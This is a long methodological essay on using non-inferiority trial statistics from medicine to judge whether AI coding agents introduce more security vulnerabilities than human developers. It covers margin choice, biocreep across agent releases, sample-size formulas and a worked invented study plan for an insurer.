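The consensus that *Lost at C* hoped to copy is also weaker than it looks. Wangge and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 232 drug trials explained how the researchers had set the margin. Investigators based the margin on their own assumption in 22% of the trials and on a guideline in under 8%. About 90% of the trials found the new drug non-inferior. These trials date from 2009 or earlier, and reporting may have improved since. But drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version did not provide a new definition.

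Julious mentions that European regulators have also discussed surveying experts to set the margin. Before the study, security specialists could say what increase they would accept for a particular system. Their answers would be more useful if they first saw what an increase would cost.

### A margin based on consequences

An organisation can estimate that cost directly. Let B be the saving per task from using the agent, q the chance that an attacker exploits a new vulnerability before anyone fixes it, and L the average loss if that happens. Each extra vulnerability then has an expected cost of q × L, and the agent's saving covers the extra risk as long as the increase in the vulnerability rate is below:

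B / (q × L)

Suppose the agent saves $200 per task, 2% of vulnerabilities are exploited, and each exploited one costs $500,000. Each extra vulnerability then has an expected cost of $10,000, so the break-even increase in the vulnerability rate is 200/10,000, or 2 percentage points. At that point the organisation takes on more risk and gains nothing, so if it wants to keep at least half of the saving, the margin should be 1 point. As with M1 and M2, 2 points is the largest margin that could be justified, and 1 point is a chosen share of it.

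These figures are invented, and realistic ones are hard to get. The table shows the break-even increase for the same $200 saving under other assumptions.

| Chance of exploitation | Loss of $50,000 | Loss of $500,000 | Loss of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80 points | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| 2% | 20 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 4 points | 0.4 points | 0.04 points |

The answers differ by a factor of 2,000, so the formula cannot produce one correct margin, but it can rule out some choices. A 3-point margin is too wide under all of these assumptions for a payment system where a breach would cost $5 million, but acceptable under all of them for an internal reporting tool where a breach could cost at most $50,000. This is a good reason to set separate margins for different systems.

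The organisation also has to decide whose losses to count. If it would pay $100,000 of a $500,000 loss and its customers would pay the rest, counting only its own share would raise the break-even increase from 2 percentage points to 10. The saving should be what remains after paying for the agent and for the time people spend reviewing its code.

### More code at the same rate

A margin on the rate per task does not limit the total number of vulnerabilities. If developers complete 1,000 tasks a year and introduce vulnerabilities in 5% of them, they produce 50 vulnerable changes. An agent with the same rate that completes 2,000 tasks a year produces 100, but in a large enough study it would still pass with any positive margin because the difference in rates is zero.

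To limit the total, the organisation has to include the number of tasks. If the developers do N_H tasks a year, the agent would do N_A, and the organisation will accept at most K extra vulnerable changes, the agent's rate has to satisfy:

p_A ≤ (N_H × p_H + K) / N_A

If the organisation accepts no increase in the total number of vulnerable changes, K is zero and the agent's rate can be at most 50/2,000, or 2.5%. That is half the developers' rate, and a non-inferiority test with a positive margin cannot show that the agent meets it. If the organisation accepts 20 extra vulnerable changes a year, the limit is 3.5%, which is still below the developers' rate.

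The extra tasks may be worth their risk, so a cap on the total number of vulnerabilities is not always the right goal. If each vulnerability has an expected cost of $10,000, a 5% rate adds $500 in expected cost to each task. The organisation should do the extra 1,000 tasks only if each is worth at least $500 more than it costs to complete. Some of them might also repair old vulnerabilities. These are reasons to choose a larger K openly, because a study that compares only rates per task leaves the increase in the total out of the decision.

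### The same flaw in many projects

Two sets of code with the same number of vulnerabilities can also carry different risks. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 projects contain a vulnerability, and that the 50 flaws are all different if developers wrote the projects but all the same if an agent did. Attackers have a 2% chance of working out how to exploit any particular flaw.

Suppose two groups of 50 projects each have one flaw per project, and attackers have a 2% chance of finding any given flaw. In the first group every flaw is different, and in the second all the projects share the same flaw. Attackers break into one project on average in both groups. However, they almost never break into more than four projects in the first group, while in the second they have a 2% chance of being able to break into all 50. The average also understates the danger of the shared flaw, since attackers have more reason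 to study a flaw that affects 50 projects than one that affects a single project. A non-inferiority test on the vulnerability rate would find no difference between the groups because both have the same number of vulnerable projects.

*Lost at C* provides a small example of how an AI model can spread one mistake. Of the 29 students with the assistant, 24 had final code that kept using memory after releasing it, and in 17 of those cases the flaw first appeared in a suggestion from the model. This happened even though the researchers had set the model to vary its suggestions between students. Cotroneo and colleagues describe AI-written code as more repetitive than human code, but this is only indirect evidence that its vulnerabilities repeat.

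Different people also make the same mistakes, so human flaws are not independent either. In the other seven cases, the student's own file contained the memory flaw before the model suggested it. Nearly everyone in Jost and colleagues' experiment failed the same check for forged requests, with or without AI. Nobody has measured how much more the flaws of a widely used agent overlap than human flaws do. Researchers could start by reporting how many different flaws the agent and the developers each introduced, and how often the most common one recurred.

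### Whether any increase is acceptable

Some security specialists would reject any positive margin. Agents can produce so much code that even a small increase in the vulnerability rate adds many vulnerabilities, and an attacker who finds a flaw shared by many programs can break into many of them. The people who bear the risk may also get none of the benefit. A patient who takes a slightly weaker drug may have fewer side effects, but a customer whose data leaks gains little from the software company's lower costs.

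Medical policy partly supports this view. The FDA's guidance reproduces a 1995 US government statement that a new treatment must be as effective as existing ones when the disease is life-threatening, or when it is contagious and has serious consequences for others. A vulnerability in a widely used software library is like a contagious disease because it can harm people who had no part in choosing the agent. In practice, though, the FDA allowed reteplase to lose up to half of streptokinase's benefit in a trial where the outcome was death.

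A margin of zero turns the study into a test of whether the agent is better than the developers. An agent exactly as secure as the developers would fail this test about 39 times out of 40, however many tasks the researchers used. The organisation would then lose the savings from using the agent without gaining any security.

Supporters of a positive margin add that an organisation can spend some of the savings on security, and that faster repair may outweigh a higher vulnerability rate. If developers introduce vulnerabilities in 5% of tasks and take 30 days to fix each one, every 100 tasks create 150 days of exposure. If an agent introduces them in 6% of tasks and each takes 20 days to fix, the total is 120 days. Central correction may also help, because the agent's maker can correct a recurring mistake once for every user, whereas each developer has to learn separately. A shared flaw is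 also easier to search for than 50 different ones.

These advantages are plausible, but an organisation should count them only if it has measured them. Correcting the model does not repair the code it has already written. Faster repair justifies a wider margin only if agent-written code is quicker to fix than human-written code would be with the same tools. Otherwise, the organisation could have its developers write the code and use an agent only to fix vulnerabilities, which would give it the faster repair without the higher vulnerability rate.

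The FDA allows a wider M2 when the main outcome is reversible or the new drug has some other important advantage. The same reasoning applies to software. A small positive margin is reasonable for an internal tool if the organisation can repair flaws before they do much damage and also limits their yearly total. For a system that holds medical records, the organisation should require the agent to be safer than its developers, because a leak cannot be undone.

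## Gradual decline across successive comparisons (biocreep)

A margin limits the loss in one comparison, but organisations replace their agents often. Suppose agent A passes against the developers, agent B then passes against A, and agent C against B. Each may be worse than the one before by less than the margin. Every study's result is then correct, but through biocreep the total loss can exceed what the organisation agreed to.

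With a relative loss at each step, the vulnerability rate grows like compound interest:

| Agents since the developers | Each 10% worse than the last | Each 20% worse than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 8.1% | 12.4% |

After five steps, the rate is 1.61 times the original (1.1⁵) in the first case and 2.49 times (1.2⁵) in the second. Absolute losses add up instead, so five losses of 1.5 percentage points, each half of a 3-point margin, would take the rate from 5% to 12.5%.

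### How easily a run of losses passes

An agent that is worse than its predecessor by the full margin passes only about 2.5% of the time, so five such agents in a row would almost never all pass. Agents with smaller losses pass more often. The table shows results for studies large enough to give an agent identical to its predecessor a 90% chance of passing, and for studies with four times as many tasks.

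| True loss at each step | Chance that all five agents pass | With four times as many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full margin | About 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 100 million |
| Half the margin | 0.7% | 59% |
| A quarter of the margin | 15% | 99% |

Larger studies therefore make it more likely that a series of gradually worse agents will all pass their non-inferiority tests, because each loss is smaller than the margin and larger studies estimate it more precisely. These probabilities apply only if every new agent is worse than the last, which may not be true.

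### New treatments are not worse on average

New treatments tested in medical non-inferiority trials seem to be about as good as the old ones. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) combined 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. The average risk ratio was 0.994 (95% interval 0.978 to 1.010), where a figure above 1 would mean that the new treatments did worse. The median non-inferiority margin was a risk ratio of 1.31. Five successive replacements, each worse by that full margin, would multiply the risk by 3.9, but five replacements at the average ratio would not raise it.

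Soonawala and colleagues acknowledge that journals may have published fewer of the trials in which the new treatment did badly. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) reduced this problem by starting from a public register of trials. They identified 83 eligible trials and found results for 63 of the 74 that had finished. The average effect favoured the new treatments, so they concluded that decline is "not imminent, at least on average". They also warned that regulators could still approve individual treatments that are worse.

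A later study from the same group, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014), estimated that risk by simulating 174 trials 10,000 times each, using their margins and sample sizes. If 69% of new treatments are truly worse than the standard, a treatment that passes the median trial has a 56% chance of being worse. If only half are truly worse, the average chance falls to 36%. Gladstone and Vach concede that this second assumption may be closer to reality. The outcome of a series of comparisons therefore depends heavily on the quality of the candidates.

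Regulators also rarely allow long chains of comparisons to form. *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 18 drugs that the FDA had approved mainly on non-inferiority evidence. It found no sign of biocreep, but noted that biocreep can't be measured without a placebo group. FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely keep the original control drug unless the newer one had proved superior. An organisation lacks this protection if it always compares its newest agent with the one it replaces.

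### When decline appears in simulations

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated sequences of 11 trials. The first compared a drug with a placebo, and the other ten each compared a new drug with an approved one. In the first trial, patients on the placebo had events such as deaths at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. A new drug had to keep at least half of the current standard's effect, and in most of the simulations it became the next comparator only if it also looked better than that standard. They called a drug ineffective if the event rate on placebo was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug. They varied the quality of the new drugs and ran each setting 1,000 times.

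| Condition | Sequences that approved an ineffective drug, in the worst setting |
|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% |
| Effects vary at random between trials | 13.3% |
| Effects fall steadily | 16.3% |
| Effects fall steadily and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the comparator | 48% |

When effects stayed constant and new drugs were on average as good as the first, at most 0.6% of sequences approved an ineffective drug. The risk rose mainly when the new drugs were weaker on average or the constancy assumption failed. Larger trials reduced the risk less when effects were falling, and even with the largest trials, up to 10.2% of sequences approved an ineffective drug.

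In one variation, the researchers made new drugs slightly weaker on average than the current standard, instead of slightly weaker than the original drug. This resembles software releases, where each version builds on the last. In one setting with steadily falling effects, the change raised the share of sequences in which an ineffective drug was approved from 0% to 23%.

The first trial also affected all the later ones. In a setting that the researchers examined closely, the first trial tended to overestimate its drug's benefit by more in the sequences that went wrong than in the others. These failures typically came late, around the ninth trial, so a few early successes would not have ruled out a later failure.

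*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) counts a new drug as a failure if it loses too much of the standard drug's benefit, even if it still beats a placebo. By that definition, the risk of biocreep can be high even when the standard's effect never changes. This definition suits coding agents better, because any large rise in vulnerabilities is a harm.

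### Comparing each release with the one before

No published study appears to have followed a series of coding agents, each accepted because it was no worse than its predecessor. The risk is inferred from the arithmetic of repeated margins and from medicine. The closest medical parallel may be heart devices. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, raises the concern that makers may test each generation of stents or valves only against the previous one. Some of the stent and valve trials in the review allowed relative margins above 1.5.

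An agent's maker might accept slightly less secure code in return for speed or lower cost, and might do so again in the next version. New versions can also arrive within months, so an organisation could go through five successive comparisons much faster than medical researchers do.

The available data do not show a general decline. Constantin (2026), in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*, reports that the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models in four rounds over about a year. The average security pass rate was 55% at the start and 56% at the end. Veracode tested models rather than full agents and had no human group, and a flat average can hide individual releases that got worse. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 had more scanner findings than its predecessor in Surikov's tests, though a single step does not establish a trend.

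The first agent in the series may also never have been compared with human developers. In that case, showing that the fifth agent is no worse than the fourth does not establish whether either is as safe as a developer. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* likewise argues that comparing two new treatments does little to advance knowledge if neither has much evidence behind it.

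### When the human baseline moves

Comparing every agent with developers does not prevent decline if the developers change too. An organisation might remeasure its developers each year, after they have come to rely on the agent it approved the year before. Their measured rate then partly reflects that agent's mistakes.

Let s now be the share of their work that developers hand to the current agent and submit unchanged. Assume that their own code keeps its original vulnerability rate, and that each new agent is worse than the latest human baseline by L percentage points. If this continues, the agent's rate settles above the original developers' rate by:

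L / (1 − s)

With an original rate of 5% and L = 2, the first agent has a rate of 7%. If developers hand over half their work, the next baseline is 6% and the next agent's rate is 8%. Later agents' rates approach 9%, 4 points above the original developers' rate. If developers hand over 80% of their work, later agents' rates approach 15%. If they hand over everything, the rate can keep rising to 100%, because the "human" baseline is the previous agent's rate.

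Developers' own skills may also decline as they lose practice at spotting insecure code, or improve as they learn better habits from the agent. No study appears to have measured either effect over several years. The Gemini experiment offers some evidence that AI help can improve password storage, but it did not test whether people kept that advantage when they later worked alone.

Undeclared AI use within individual studies adds to biocreep. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. If a worse treatment passes this way and becomes the comparator in the next trial, the next treatment has a lower standard to meet.

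### A cap on the total loss

The most direct remedy is to cap the total loss and test every new agent against the original comparator. If the cap is 3 percentage points and the original developers' rate was 5%, each study has to rule out a rate of 8% or more, regardless of how many agents came in between. In *A victim of its own progress*, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that researchers studying migraine drugs base margins at least partly on the original placebo trials instead of only on the latest comparison between two drugs.

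Under a cap, studies need more tasks as agents approach the limit. If the cap is 3 points, an agent that is truly 2 points worse than the original developers is only 1 point inside it, so it needs about nine times as many tasks to pass as an agent that matches them. Dividing the cap between releases requires even larger studies. Five equal steps would allow 0.6 points each, and every study would need about 25 times as many tasks as one with a 3-point margin.

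An organisation that has compared each agent only with its predecessor can add up the measured differences as a rough check. If each of five studies has an interval of plus or minus 1.5 points, the interval for the total is about plus or minus 3.4 points, which is often too wide to show that the agents have stayed within the cap. The total is also reliable only if each agent performed as well when it was the comparator as when it was new.

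### Keeping a fixed human reference set

To avoid recruiting developers for every release, an organisation can keep a fixed human reference set of private tasks and the code developers wrote for them under recorded conditions. Each new agent does the same tasks. Auditors then examine the stored human code and the agent's code together, without knowing which is which, so that the same detection methods apply to both.

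The reference set is easy to reuse, but any chance error in the original measurement carries over to every later comparison. If the developers' true rate is 5%, the rate measured on a set of 1,000 tasks will be 6% or more about one time in twelve, and the limit for every later agent would then be at least one percentage point too high. The researchers should include this uncertainty in every interval. Treating the old human rate as exact would repeat the mistake that produced the 48% figure in Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations.

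Giving new tasks to developers under the original conditions would provide an independent measurement, but it would cost far more, especially if the original developers worked without AI. An organisation can more easily rerun an old agent if its maker still offers it or the organisation has its own copy of the model.

### Comparing with the best agent so far

The FDA recommends using the most effective drug as the control when several are available, and the 2015 simulation study reaches the same conclusion. For coding agents, this would stop the standard from falling each time a slightly worse release passes. An organisation can also approve an agent for use but not as a future comparator. GAO found that the FDA had approved one drug but noted in its review that the drug would be unsuitable as a control in later trials.

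The best agent so far can be too strict a standard if it is no longer available. Rejecting the new agent could then return the work to developers who introduce more vulnerabilities than the new agent would, as can also happen with an expert comparator.

The best result is also likely to be partly luck. *Some essential considerations in the design and conduct of non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, Odem-Davis and colleagues, 2011) calls this "random high" bias. If five agents all have a true rate of 5% and each does 1,000 tasks, the lowest measured rate will be about 4.2% on average. Researchers should therefore retest the best agent alongside the new one instead of relying on its old score.

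Testing several agents in the same study also helps, because they are all compared with the same control. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* uses this approach to compare different lengths of treatment and avoids the decline that can result from repeatedly replacing the control. The approach works only for agents available at the same time, so it cannot cover later releases.

### Why a frozen reference gets old

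Fleming and colleagues explain that an old estimate of a drug's effect can stop applying when the patients, supportive care, causes of the disease or measured outcome change. A set of coding tasks can become outdated in similar ways. Teams adopt new languages and frameworks, some of which prevent old mistakes by default, and attackers find new techniques. Developers also start asking agents to write whole features instead of single functions, so an agent could match the reference on small tasks but do badly on the work it now gets.

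New security knowledge can even make an old reference too lenient. Suppose 3% of the stored human solutions use a library function that everyone considered safe at the time, and researchers later find a flaw in it. If those solutions had no other vulnerability, auditors using current rules would raise the human vulnerability rate from 5% to 8%. A new agent that avoids the function would then have 3 percentage points more room for other vulnerabilities. Auditors should therefore report the comparison both with and without flaws that nobody could have known about when the developers wrote the code.

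Replacing a fifth of the tasks each year would keep the set current, but the developers who do the new tasks may have changed. To check for this, researchers can give one agent both the old and the new tasks, provided the old ones were not in its training data. If the agent's vulnerability rate is similar on both but the developers' rate is clearly higher on the new ones, the developers' code has probably become less secure. The organisation should then keep the earlier human rate as its limit until it understands why.

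## Sample size, analysis and a worked study plan

The study has to be large enough to rule out the agent being worse than developers by the margin or more, whether the comparison uses newly recruited developers or a stored set of developers' code. This usually takes thousands of tasks, because most tasks produce no vulnerability.

### How many tasks

For two separate groups of tasks, the number needed in each group is about:

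n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_H(1 − p_H)] / [M − (p_A − p_H)]²

With z_α set to 1.96, an agent that is worse than developers by exactly M has a 2.5% chance of passing. With z_β set to 1.28, an agent whose true rate matches the assumed one has a 90% chance of passing, which is the study's power. Researchers have to estimate p_A and p_H, preferably from a pilot. The table assumes that developers introduce a vulnerability in 5% of tasks.

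| Agent's true rate | Tasks per group, M = 2 points | M = 1 point | M = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 370 | 620 | 840 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 2,300 | 4,000 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 6% | 10,900 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Assuming that the agent is safer than the developers allows a much smaller study, but that study will be too small if the agent is only as safe as they are. An organisation that expected the agent to have a rate of 4% would plan 1,000 tasks per group. If the agent's true rate was 5%, the same as the developers', its chance of passing would fall from 90% to about 54%.

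For a margin R on the ratio of the two rates, the formula becomes:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [(1 − p_A)/p_A + (1 − p_H)/p_H] / [ln R − ln(p_A/p_H)]²

With R = 1.5 and both rates at 5%, each group needs about 2,400 tasks. If both rates turn out to be 2%, each needs about 6,300. Because rarer events require a larger sample, the FDA suggests watching the combined event rate during a trial, without looking at the groups separately, and enlarging the trial if events are rarer than expected. In a draft, the European Medicines Agency warns that even this kind of adjustment can substantially raise the risk of a false pass in a non-inferiority comparison, and accepts it only with special statistical methods. It is simpler to estimate the rates in a good pilot before setting the sample size.

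### Tasks that resemble each other

These formulas treat every task as a separate piece of evidence. Ten tasks by one developer are worth less than that, because a developer who forgets to check permissions once will probably forget again. If each developer does m tasks and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the required number of tasks grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each developer completes ten tasks and the correlation between results from the same developer is 0.1, the required number of tasks rises by a factor of 1.9, from 2,500 per group to about 4,750. The effect can be much larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage.

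Ignoring this problem makes the interval too narrow, which makes a bad agent more likely to pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

An organisation does not need to correct for clustering by developer if all its developers take part and it only wants to draw conclusions about them, because it has not sampled developers. If it wants to draw conclusions about other developers, it does need the correction, and the number of developers matters more than the number of tasks. If results from the same developer have a correlation of 0.1, 40 developers cannot provide more evidence than 400 independent tasks would, however many tasks they complete.

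### Running the agent again

Although agents are cheap to rerun, running one ten times on each of 250 tasks is a poor substitute for running it once on each of 2,500 tasks, because an agent tends to get the same result on the same task. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and solved 10 every time, and variation between runs of the same task made up only 34% of the total variance. The 1,024 runs therefore measure the agent's general success rate about as precisely as single runs of 182 different tasks, and no number of extra reruns would raise that figure above 194.

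A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, was even more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), it attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each, and only two tasks had mixed results. Both studies measured success rather than security. Security may vary more, judging by Surikov's repeated runs.

Reruns help to compare agents on a fixed set of tasks. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point gain on a benchmark of 500 coding tasks takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point gain about 36. But an organisation wants to know how agents will perform on next year's tasks, and more runs of the same 500 cannot show how unusual those 500 are.

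If researchers repeat tasks, they should average the runs for each task and count the task once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which three repeats of five tasks produced only five paired observations.

### Giving both sides the same task

Pairing saves more human effort than rerunning. A developer and the agent each do the same task from the same version of the code, without seeing the other's work. If d is the share of tasks on which only one of them introduces a vulnerability, the number of tasks needed is:

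n = (z_α + z_β)² × [d − (p_A − p_H)²] / [M − (p_A − p_H)]²

Suppose the agent and the developers each introduce vulnerabilities on 5% of tasks, and the agent does so on half of the tasks where the developers do. Then d is 5%, and with a 2-point margin the developers need to do about 1,300 tasks instead of 2,500.

The reduction in sample size from pairing depends on how often the agent and the developer fail on the same tasks. In the data from Barrak and colleagues, matching agent and human changes by repository and date cut the required sample size by about 27% compared with unmatched groups. In *Change2Task* (2026), four agents attempted 200 tasks in an original and a modernised version, three times each. The two versions gave the same result in 88.8% of pairs, which cut the required sample size by about 77%. Pairing a developer and an agent on the same task would probably give a reduction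 between these two, since they share the task but work differently.

With pairing, only one of the two changes can go into the live software, and reviewers may be careless with a change they know nobody will use. If that is a serious concern, the researchers can keep separate groups and give the agent more of the tasks. With four agent tasks for every developer task, the number of developer tasks falls from 2,500 to about 1,560, but the auditors have to examine 7,800 changes instead of 5,000.

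### Unfinished, missing and misassigned tasks

Researchers usually analyse every participant in the group they were assigned to, even if they switched treatment or quit. This intention-to-treat analysis is cautious in a superiority trial but not necessarily in a non-inferiority trial, where mixing the groups can hide a harm.

Researchers traditionally analysed everyone they randomised, then added a per-protocol analysis, which leaves out everyone who broke the study's rules. Wangge and colleagues found that 41.8% of non-inferiority drug trials reported both analyses. But leaving out people or tasks undoes the randomisation. If developers in the human group break the rules by using the agent, mainly on hard tasks, removing those tasks leaves that group with easier ones and makes the agent look worse. Removing the tasks the agent gave up on makes it look better. The European Medicines Agency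 now advises companies to include everyone they randomised and to avoid per-protocol analysis by default. It also says they should not simply ignore a participant's switch to the other group's treatment.

For coding agents, the solution depends on why the work moved between the agent and a developer. If a developer finishes a task for the agent, the task stays in the agent's group, but the researchers have to report how often this happened. An agent with a 7% vulnerability rate that finishes only half of its tasks will appear to have a rate of 6% if developers do the other half at 5%. The organisation would lose this reduction if it later stopped developers from taking over tasks.

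If a developer uses the agent against the rules, the researchers should keep the task in the human group and shrink the margin to account for the contaminated share, as with hidden agent code in public repositories.

Some tasks will have no result, perhaps because a project closed before the audit. The FDA suggests filling such gaps on the assumption that the new treatment is inferior. Here, that means giving the agent's missing tasks the developers' rate plus the margin. If the agent still passes, the missing tasks probably don't affect the conclusion.

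### Several agents, several endpoints

If an organisation tests five agents that are each worse by exactly the margin, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 12%. Holm's method corrects for this by ranking the five p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.025/5, the next below 0.025/4, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every comparison, not just the ones chosen for reporting. To keep 90% power at the strictest threshold, each group needs about 42% more tasks.

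A study needs no correction for multiple testing if an agent must pass every test, such as one against an absolute margin and one against a ratio margin, but each added test lowers the chance that a good agent passes.

An agent that passes the non-inferiority test may also be safer than the developers. If the study has one main endpoint and one agent, the researchers can use the same confidence interval to test for superiority, which the FDA says does not increase the risk of error. The European Medicines Agency asks companies to plan this second test in advance. If the study has several endpoints, the researchers also have to fix the order of the tests in advance.

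### An invented study from start to finish

A car insurer makes about 25,000 routine changes a year to its internal software. Its developers use a coding assistant, and the company wants to know whether to give this work to a coding agent. The comparator is the company's own developers working with their usual assistant. Changes from both the developers and the agent go through the usual review, and a developer takes over any task the agent cannot finish.

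The insurer includes every routine request that arrives over about four months, except emergency repairs. It groups related requests, with an average of three per group, because whoever starts a feature normally finishes it. After a manager has written the requests and recorded their risk level, a program randomly assigns each whole group to the agent or the developers, balancing the two sides within each project and risk level. Nobody can move a request afterwards.

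The agent's maker agrees to keep one version available throughout the study. The insurer freezes the instructions, tools and settings. If the maker changes the model anyway, the study stops and the insurer makes no claim about the new version.

The endpoint is the share of tasks with at least one new vulnerability at merge. Auditors who do not know who wrote the code examine every change, and a second auditor confirms each vulnerability with a working exploit. To measure what the auditors miss, the researchers plant flaws in 500 copies of changes from each group. In the pilot, auditors found 80% of planted flaws.

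The positive control is an older agent that introduced vulnerabilities in 8% of pilot tasks, compared with 5% for developers. It works on copies of 1,800 of the tasks given to the agent being tested, which gives the study about a 90% chance of detecting that the older agent is worse than developers. If the study misses this difference, as even a sound study will about one time in ten, the insurer will treat a pass by the tested agent as inconclusive.

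The margin is 2 percentage points. The insurer expects to save $150 per task and puts the expected cost of each vulnerability at $5,000, so it would break even if the agent's vulnerability rate were 3 points higher than the developers'. A 2-point margin preserves a third of the saving. An agent within that margin could still introduce up to 500 more vulnerable changes a year than the developers, and an insurer that considers this too many should choose a smaller margin and pay for a larger study. The study must also show that the agent's rate is less than 1.5 times the developers' rate, in case the latter is lower than expected, and that the agent's rate is below 7%.

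The number of tasks grows with each complication:

| Reason | Tasks per group |
|---|---|
| Both rates at 5%, perfect detection | 2,500 |
| Auditors miss 20% of vulnerable tasks | 3,150 |
| Related tasks go to the same side (three per group, correlation 0.1) | 3,800 |
| 5% of tasks have no audit result | 4,000 |
| The auditors' miss rate is itself an estimate | 4,300 |

The auditors therefore examine 8,600 ordinary changes, another 1,800 by the older agent and 1,000 with planted flaws, for a total of 11,400. Each change takes an hour and costs $100 to audit, so the audit costs about $1.1 million. That is expensive for a study, but the insurer expects the agent to save $3.75 million a year.

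For the main analysis, the researchers divide each group's confirmed rate by the share of planted flaws that the auditors found in its code. They then calculate a 95% interval for the difference between the groups, allowing for related tasks and for uncertainty in the share found. They also test the method by repeatedly splitting the developers' pilot tasks into random halves, which have no true difference, and comparing the two halves. If far more than 5% of the resulting intervals exclude zero, the method makes them too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a similar check with two samples of the same model.

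The study ends at 8,600 tasks, and the insurer cannot declare a pass before then. Testing at five evenly spaced points and stopping at the first pass would raise the risk of a false pass from 2.5% to about 7%. The insurer can stop early for harm without raising that risk, and will do so if the agent introduces two critical vulnerabilities that reach the live software or if, halfway through, the whole interval is above 2 points.

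### What the insurer could claim

In each of the four possible results below, the developers' corrected rate is 5%, the auditors found 80% of the planted flaws in both groups, and the study detected that the older agent was worse.

| Result | Agent's rate | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 5.3% | 0.3 (−0.9 to 1.5) | 1.06 (0.84 to 1.34) |
| Pass, and better | 3.5% | −1.5 (−2.6 to −0.4) | 0.70 (0.54 to 0.91) |
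| Inconclusive | 6.2% | 1.2 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 1.24 (0.99 to 1.56) |
| Failure | 8.5% | 3.5 (2.1 to 4.9) | 1.70 (1.37 to 2.11) |

After the first result, the insurer can say that this version of the agent, with its review process, is non-inferior to the insurer's developers using their assistant, with a margin of 2 percentage points, on routine changes to internal software. It cannot call the agent "as safe as a human", or extend the claim to its public website or the agent's next version. The missing tasks are unlikely to change the result. Filling in the missing data as the FDA suggests raises the difference only from 0.3 to 0.4 points, and the agent's missing tasks would have to be about 10 points worse than the developers' for the agent to fail the test.

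The second result also supports a claim that the agent is safer on this work, provided that the insurer planned the superiority test.

With the third result, the insurer can claim neither that the agent is non-inferior nor that it is worse. It should not keep adding tasks until the upper limit drops below 2, for the same reason that it should not stop at the first pass. It could run a new study, but that study would need about seven times as many tasks if the agent's true rate is 6.2%.

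The whole interval lies above the margin, so the insurer can say that the agent is worse than the human developers by more than 2 points on these tasks. It should keep the developers on the work, and could check which kinds of vulnerability the agent introduced before testing a new version or new instructions.

### What to register and report

Before the first task begins, the researchers should publish the plan with a date they cannot change. If the plan contains security details that would help an attacker, they can deposit it privately and release those parts later. The plan should include the analysis code, the rules for including tasks and for handling missing and misassigned ones, and the exact wording of the claim each result would support.

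CONSORT, a set of standards for reporting randomised trials in medicine, has had an extension for non-inferiority trials since 2006. The EQUATOR Network's *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2013) announced the current version, by Piaggio and colleagues. The main CONSORT standards have changed since, but the *CONSORT 2025 statement* recommends using the existing extensions until new ones are ready. Kummervold and colleagues recommend using the non-inferiority extension in telemedicine as far as it applies, and the same advice suits software.

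Under the extension, researchers report the margin, how they chose it, the sample size calculation, and whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided. They also state how closely the participants, treatments and outcomes match those of the trials that established the standard treatment. A coding study would make the equivalent comparison with earlier audits of the same developers. A CONSORT flow diagram would show how many tasks the researchers assigned to each side, how many a developer took over and how many the auditors examined.

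A checklist does not guarantee good reports. Wangge and colleagues saw no general improvement in reporting after the 2006 extension.

### When the numbers are out of reach

Few organisations can audit 11,400 changes. A study can be smaller if it uses only risky tasks, such as login systems and file uploads. If both the agent and the developers introduce vulnerabilities in 20% of these tasks, a ratio margin of 1.5 needs about 510 tasks per group instead of 2,400. The reduction applies only to a ratio margin, because a 2-point absolute margin would need about 8,400 tasks per group at that rate. Routine tasks also go untested, so an agent that handles logins well but leaks a password in one routine change out of twenty could pass. The organisation should therefore limit its claim to the risky work.

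Several organisations could instead run the same plan and pool their results. They would share the cost, and the result would apply more widely, but an agent could pass on the pooled results while doing badly at one of the organisations. Matching existing agent and human changes, as Barrak and colleagues did, costs even less and can supply thousands of pairs. However, it gives up random assignment, so the result may depend on which tasks people chose to give the agent.

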